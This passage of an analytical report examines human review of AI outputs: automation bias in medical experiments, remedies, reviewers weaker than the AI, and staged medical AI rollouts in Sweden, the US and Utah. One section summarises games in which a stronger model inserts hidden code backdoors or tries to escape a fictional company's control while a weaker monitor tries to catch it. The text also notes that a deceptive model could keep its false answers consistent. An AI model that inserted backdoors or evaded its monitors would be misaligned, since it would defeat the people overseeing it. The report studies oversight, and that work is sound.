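Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely and the very experienced radiologists only partly. This may be because the tasks differed. The residents read written findings, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones, so anyone who knew what the findings meant could see the conflict. The radiologists had to judge an image. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers of brain scans,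 had a result closer to the residents', even though it used images. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, while very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in 30 with or without the AI.

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a suggestion with every image, so the results don't show how they would have done on the same images without one. A crossover study can show this because each participant works under both conditions. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues had 40 clinicians look for a torn knee ligament in 200 scans, once with AI and once without, 14 days apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with AI.

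Accuracy rose on average, but it fell in the roughly 9% of readings where the AI was wrong. The published counts imply that on those scans clinicians were right about 77% of the time alone and 67% with the AI's help. On the scans that the AI read correctly, they went from 88% to 99%. With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 833 readings but changed 132 from right to wrong, and those 132 made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that remained. Every clinician the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

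This AI was well worth having, but the clinicians caught fewer of its errors than their unaided accuracy would suggest. A hospital that tests doctors without AI will therefore overestimate how many AI errors they catch. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also left people less accurate than no advice. Wang's experiment was a laboratory exercise in which clinicians read 200 scans for a single injury and were not responsible for any patient. Two of its authors worked for an AI company.

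Language models give doctors reasons as well as answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received unaltered advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Reviewers who did not know the group assignments scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

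The effect on a physician who reads wrong advice is probably larger. Only three cases had errors, so if the groups did equally well on the others, the drop on those three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

Most of these experiments are small, and they show participants far more AI errors than a system in clinical use should make. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The direction of the effect is much more consistent than its size. The 19.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how accurate a junior radiologist would be in practice when the software makes a mistake.

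### Remedies

A remedy can help reviewers tell wrong outputs from sound ones, or merely make them more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these two effects, but they are easy to confuse in an experiment where many outputs are wrong. Suppose a warning leads reviewers to reject an extra 20% of wrong outputs and an extra 5% of sound ones. If half the outputs are wrong, as in some of the medical experiments, the warning looks excellent. In the online shop, where 2% of 10,000 refunds are wrong, it would stop 40 more wrong refunds and delay refunds to 490 more honest customers.

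**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** Designers hope that reviewers who form their own view before seeing the AI's answer will be harder to sway. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their own. They disagreed with the AI 499 times and switched to its diagnosis in 395 of those cases, nearly always correctly. Among these disagreements, they rejected at least two-thirds of the AI's wrong suggestions, but only 33 of their 104 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. They also changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, including 33 that the AI had agreed with. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the study could not measure the effect of deciding first.

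Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the AI's evidence without getting a recommendation. People who received recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Those who explored the evidence kept about the same standard as people without AI, but they were no better at telling real themes from false ones, and took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. Withholding the recommendation may still be worth the extra time where a false positive would be harmful, such as when naming a suspect.

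*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider why the AI might be wrong. They accepted bad advice less often than people who only saw explanations, though the most effective methods were often the ones people found frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews such "cognitive forcing" methods, reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent, especially among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

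Forcing has better evidence for raising the catch rate than the other changes to how people review. But the people in these experiments may only have become more suspicious of all advice. The method also suits a doctor with a few hard cases better than a programmer with hundreds of approval prompts, who would soon type the same reason every time.

**Explanations** have a weaker record. The AuntMinnie news report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states nine cases of hospital patients. When the AI was systematically biased, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant. An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

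*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people that help to explain this. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation that points to the line of a tax return where a figure came from would meet that condition. A paragraph of plausible medical reasoning probably would not, because a doctor has to redo much of the diagnosis to check it.

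Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make browser agents' work easier to check. They first compared three summaries of an agent's work with 12 participants, who caught the smallest share of errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the largest with a list of the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, an organisation should treat faster review with the same catch rate as a time saving, not a safety improvement.

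**Confidence ratings.** After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, as RSNA, a radiologists' society, reports. Wang's clinicians saw a colour-coded confidence figure and had been warned that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable, but they still made more mistakes on those scans. The researchers then calculated that if the AI had given no diagnosis on the 16 riskiest of the 200 scans, it would have spoiled 77 readings instead of 132 and corrected 806 instead of 833. This approach is promising because it removes the misleading advice instead of asking people to resist it. But the researchers tested it on the same data they used to choose the risky scans, and total mistakes would have fallen by only 9%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests a similar idea, but on simulated clinicians.

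A rating from another source may work better than the system's own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. The advice contained planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians were also told how accurate the model generally was, and saw a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so some of the gain could come from general suspicion of the advice. The ratings for each case give physicians new information about which advice to doubt, but will mislead them when the three models share ChatGPT's mistake.

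**Training.** The physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that such a course is not enough, but not whether it helped. Wang's clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand, and the result was similar. Judging by the advanced residents, there is better evidence that medical training protects reviewers than that AI training does, but three more years of residency would take too long for an organisation preparing a launch.

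The obvious response to Anthropic's experiment is to show people fewer prompts, and users have already done this themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These reports show how approval fails, but not how often. None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to see few or many prompts.

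If the number of prompts caused the whole decline over a session, Anthropic's figures suggest that keeping sessions short would by itself have raised the testers' catch rate to roughly 17%. Raising it much further would also require prompts that show what the command will do, as the failed checks did for the programmers who found the visible defects.

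## Experiments in which the AI is more able than its reviewer

A rested, careful reviewer can still make a system's work worse if the system is better at the task. This difference in skill is the ability gap, and an organisation widens it whenever it installs a better model and keeps the same reviewers. The danger then comes more from reviewers who study a correct answer, disagree with it and change it than from lapses of attention.

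### Results from pooled experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

To compare tests with different scoring, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better.

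| Person and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One of the experiments shows the difference in two tasks where the AI was right 73% of the time and people saw its answers in the same format. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. A company that only compared its staff's work with and without the AI would count both results as successes.

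Simple arithmetic shows why review gets harder as the system improves. Suppose the system is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

f ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a system is 73% accurate, the reviewer's correction rate must be at least 2.7 times their spoiling rate for review not to lower accuracy. The ratio rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%. A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones would raise a system's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but lower a better system's from 95% to about 93%. In practice the second result would probably be worse, because a better model's remaining errors may be mostly subtle ones, as in the online shop.

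The average loss of 0.23 is less certain than it looks, because results varied enormously between experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores also slightly favours the single performer, because luck partly determines which score is higher.

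Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but experiments with newer kinds have found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

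In the 2026 analysis, people did much better with AI than alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. This leaves less support for one part of the earlier result, and it is doubtful that a strong reviewer and a weaker generative model will usually do as well together as the people who classified birds.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this analysis. A model from another company rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong figures among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these checks as small and note that different models can make similar mistakes.

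### Doctors as the weaker party

On some cases, doctors are now much less accurate than an AI system whose diagnoses they would be an obvious choice to review. Microsoft AI announced one such result in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

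*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the work, describes the test. Researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information only on request, so a doctor or an AI system must choose which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis.

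EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These figures overstate the gap in a well-run hospital, because the physicians were generalists working alone and a hospital would send many of the hard cases to specialists. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in another comparison, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%.

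The Microsoft study also compared doctors with the system but did not have them review its diagnoses. The scores still indicate how good a reviewer would have to be. MAI-DxO was right in about 252 of the hard cases and wrong in 52. A physician who wrongly changed only a tenth of the right diagnoses would have to correct about half of the wrong ones to keep the score from falling. That would be hard for someone who solves 36% of the cases alone, particularly if the cases the system gets wrong are also harder for people. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own every time they disagreed would bring the score down to 36%.

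Experiments that gave doctors access to a language model have had mixed results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a paper on summaries of medical guidance, cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with a language model diagnosed no more accurately than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than the doctors. Access to a more accurate model evidently doesn't guarantee that doctors will know when to follow it. The paper also cites McDuff and colleagues, who found that doctors improved with a model's help.

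### How a weaker reviewer can still help

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, and then the reviewer's skill at the original task hardly matters. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare hormone disorder may still be able to order the blood test that confirms it.

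This advantage disappears for claims that something does not exist. A dispatcher can add up the length of a proposed delivery route in seconds, but may have to solve the whole problem again to confirm that no shorter route exists. A claim that a program contains no hidden fault is similarly hard to check, because one successful test run gives little evidence about the inputs nobody tried.

A reviewer can also have information that the system lacks. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor at the bedside might see that a patient is struggling to breathe before anyone has written it down, and could rightly overrule a system with better medical knowledge.

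But this advantage can shrink even if the reviewer doesn't change. MAI-DxO can already ask for a patient's history and test results. Giving such a system a camera and a microphone might remove most of what a bedside doctor could add. A reviewer's advantage in factual knowledge can shrink too, because newer models are often trained on more data.

Finally, a weaker reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the AI's. In the bird task, if people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 95% of the time. Together they reached 90%, close to that ceiling. For hotel reviews, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 88%, but together they reached only 69%. Different mistakes are useful only if the reviewer can tell whose answer to trust in each case, which is hard for people who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews.

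### Games between stronger and weaker models

Few experiments vary the size of the ability gap systematically. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so by having language models play against each other. One role, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, called Houdini after the escape artist. They scored both roles with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

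1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

Each model has separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, plus a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues propose that as general ability increases, a model's rating at a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

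One test of this idea used a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 16 is certain to win, because the opponent can reach only 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. Models that worked this out reached the upper plateau, since extra intelligence cannot improve on a perfect strategy. This means a weak reviewer can keep up with a much stronger system if the reviewer's task is simple enough to do perfectly.

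The main experiments used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer in a group with five innocent villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that Houdini added to a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
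| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is a difference in general rating. The percentages are estimates from the fitted curves. They apply to a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The calculation uses the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps, each with a 70% chance of success, has a 49% chance.

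The judge's 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. In the other games random play almost never wins, so a 10% success rate reflects some ability to catch a stronger opponent, though far too little to rely on.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a task that companies already give reviewers. Houdini has to add a fault that passes the program's normal tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. A backdoor by GPT-4o escaped all but three of the Guards. Stronger models won more often as Houdini, mainly because their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those by stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, but the programs were short, and Engels and colleagues say the backdoors would often be obvious to a person.

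Models played every role in these games. Doctors have no Chatbot Arena rating, so a hospital cannot use the curves to calculate how well its doctors would oversee a particular system. The models date from early 2025 or before, and those in the Houdini role were following instructions to escape oversight. A refund agent that misreads a policy does not try to hide the mistake, so its errors should be easier to catch than a deliberate attack.

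General ability helped the Guard more than Houdini in three of the games, but it helped Houdini more in Backdoor Code. The size of an ability gap therefore doesn't by itself determine whether oversight will work. An organisation that upgrades both its AI system and its AI monitor may end up safer on one task and less safe on another.

### Help for the weaker reviewer

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and researchers hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. An AI critic points out possible faults in another model's work. Both methods give the reviewer something easier to assess than the original problem, but the reviewer still has to decide what to believe.

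A persuasive assistant can make a reviewer's decision worse. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a single AI adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues were concerned with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who knows that a system is usually right starts out expecting its answer to be correct. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that was right on exactly three of the four. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

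Participants scored 55% before they used the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it, a simple form of debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, however, those who had read both sides were clearly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit from debate when weak language models were the judges, but the judges did worse when the overseen model was right.

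Some participants caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model simply changed to the right answer. Neither kind of success is likely to last, since a better model should contradict itself less, and a deceptive one could keep its false answers consistent.

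The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received, with each answer, a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test it. For each wrong answer, experts thought at least one question on the list was likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

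The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, people without them 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Research made participants more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results. People who questioned a language model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they had a longer conversation with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. That is a sensible way to combine their knowledge with the model's, but it involves little checking and stops working once the model knows everything the reviewer knows.

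Help from a separate source may work better, as it did when other models' ratings warned physicians about doubtful advice. But half of the cases in that trial contained planted errors, so reviewers could improve on the advice just by correcting wrong advice at a higher rate than they spoiled right advice. When the model is right three times in four, as in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the first rate has to be more than three times the second, so a method that worked in the trial could still fail.

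People and AI can also divide the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that gave them separate parts of a task had better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two alone. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, though the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, because experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. Still, it makes sense for a doctor to examine the patient and check that the system has the right facts, rather than second-guess its final diagnosis.

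### When to keep case-by-case review

These experiments suggest that an organisation should keep a person in charge of correcting individual outputs only if the person and the system together cause less expected harm than the system alone. To find out, it needs to test the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same kind of cases. It should repeat the comparison when a new model first outperforms the reviewers, because reviewers who used to help may then begin to do damage.

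Accuracy is a poor measure of harm in this comparison. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and its reviewer corrects 20 of them but changes 30 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. If each corrected error would have cost €2,000 and each new error costs €500, the reviewer still prevents €40,000 of harm and causes €15,000. The meta-analyses mostly measure average performance, so they cannot show how often a reviewer who lowers accuracy is still worth having.

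If the reviewer fails the test, the organisation can keep people in the scheme but limit their power to override the system. It could allow overrides only when the reviewer can name a failed check or a fact the system did not have. It could also let the reviewer stop a dangerous action but not substitute a different answer. Both limits reduce the number of right answers the reviewer spoils, though they may also let through errors that the reviewer sensed but couldn't explain.

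A reviewer can pass this test and still let through more harm than the organisation has said it will accept. A test on honest mistakes also doesn't show what would happen with a system that hides its errors, as Houdini does.

The comparison also requires someone to know the right answers, which becomes harder as the system surpasses everyone available to judge it. Recchia and colleagues could rely on experts to verify their questions, and the medical journal's cases came with an expected diagnosis. Without a known answer, an organisation may have to wait for outcomes, such as whether a repaired machine breaks down again, before it can tell whether its reviewers are improving the system's work or making it worse.

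## Trials and staged release of medical AI

A trial in a working health service avoids the unrealistic error rates and low stakes of the laboratory experiments on radiologists. It can also compare whole oversight schemes, which are usually what a hospital has to choose between. The best trials so far have tested systems that do one job.

### One radiologist or two

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a scheme in which an AI program, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 that determined how many radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves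 sensitivity*.

Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this scheme or to standard double reading without AI. The scheme cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Having one radiologist read each scan would have cut it by half, so only about a tenth of the scans seem to have had two readers.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the final results, on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sánchez gives the main figures:

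| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in detection is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in interval cancers is much less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had aimed to show that the AI scheme was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and they did.

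Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, considers the extra detection a benefit because most of the tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but the MASAI trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

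The AI scheme, which used one radiologist for most scans, did at least as well as two radiologists without AI. The trial does not show that the program could work alone, because a radiologist read every scan. The score is also a poor guide to the cancers that people miss. In a study that compared versions of the program on past scans, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers were probably not yet visible, but if a visible one scored below 10, the MASAI rule would have sent the scan to a single radiologist.

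### An eye test without a specialist

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist having to read the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

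The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect one disease, diabetic retinopathy, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it, and only with one model of camera. If the software cannot analyse the photographs, staff take new ones, and if those fail too, they refer the patient. These limits made the system practical to test, but they also mean that it does not check for other diseases, such as glaucoma, that an eye specialist might notice during the same examination.

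A trial with 900 people replaced the specialist's review. Sánchez reports that the system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting targets set in advance.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The system correctly refers 87 of them, misses 13, and also refers 84 healthy people. A specialist examines everyone referred and can correct those 84 mistakes, but nobody reviews the 829 clear results, 13 of which are wrong. Physician oversight therefore covers only one of the system's two possible answers. Whether 13 missed cases are acceptable is a matter of judgment, but the trial gave the FDA an estimate on which to base that judgment.

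### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing prescriptions is a much broader task. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic handles renewals, which are normally reserved for licensed professionals. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the chatbot may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan.

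Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or bottle. The system checks a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. A physician gets the case if:

- pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the information conflicts, falls outside guidelines or suggests a complication from the drug
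- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

About 190 drugs are eligible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The agreement reduces review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

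Published accounts of these thresholds differ. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) apply the figure of 250 to each class of drugs, not to the whole pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases. The state can amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the differences. Whether the figure of 250 applies to each class or to the whole pilot matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug.

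### Results and criticism in Utah

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious.

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, but that figure uses a generous definition of agreement. If the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and it counted as agreement if either of them approved. Both physicians also judged the case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a fainting spell, all three could agree and be wrong.

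By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, that is more than 2% of those completed. The state has since begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Physicians were still approving every prescription renewal, so the lack of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and physicians together.

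The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused a day later because a physician was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a fair answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026) has since urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

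Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic made a more specific criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They found nothing in public documents to show that the system can read laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

In its memorandum, the Utah office replies that pharmacists and busy clinics also renew prescriptions with little information. It accepts that this defence is incomplete because a full medical record matters most in long-term illness. It still recommends encouraging rather than requiring patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, for two main reasons. About a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access under a stricter rule, and the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most.

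That second reason is weak, because the exclusions evidently protect patients less than their description suggests. The same memorandum proposes that patients have recent blood tests if they take chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, or any of three drugs that prevent clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that patients need blood tests to use safely.

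Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They regard the system as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah has approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

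### What a stage can establish

The advantage of staged release over an immediate launch is that physicians must at first approve every decision the AI makes. Their disagreements with it give an estimate of how often it would go wrong alone, and patients are spared the errors that the physicians catch. Checking decisions afterwards can still help, since a patient with a 90-day supply may have taken only a few tablets when the physician notices a mistake, but it would not help someone who has already had a serious bleed.

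The eye test had to meet fixed targets. The Utah agreement lists things to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no such targets for them.

The early phases are also too small to rule out rare harms. If physicians found no serious error in 250 independent renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. At that rate, a million renewals a year would still include about 2,400 serious errors. These figures assume that physicians recognise every serious error, so the real uncertainty is greater.

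A good result also applies only to the version that was tested. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overly cautious decisions. Unless the system also gets better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, it will then approve more unsafe ones. The physicians' agreement with the cautious version would be weak evidence for the new one. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs, but the current pilot provides no direct evidence about them.

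In the comparison of Transpara versions, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one. A clinic that used the newer version would probably have two radiologists read more of the scans that contain cancer. But MASAI did not test how radiologists behave with that version, and they might examine low-scoring scans less carefully once they learned how rarely those scans contained a cancer.

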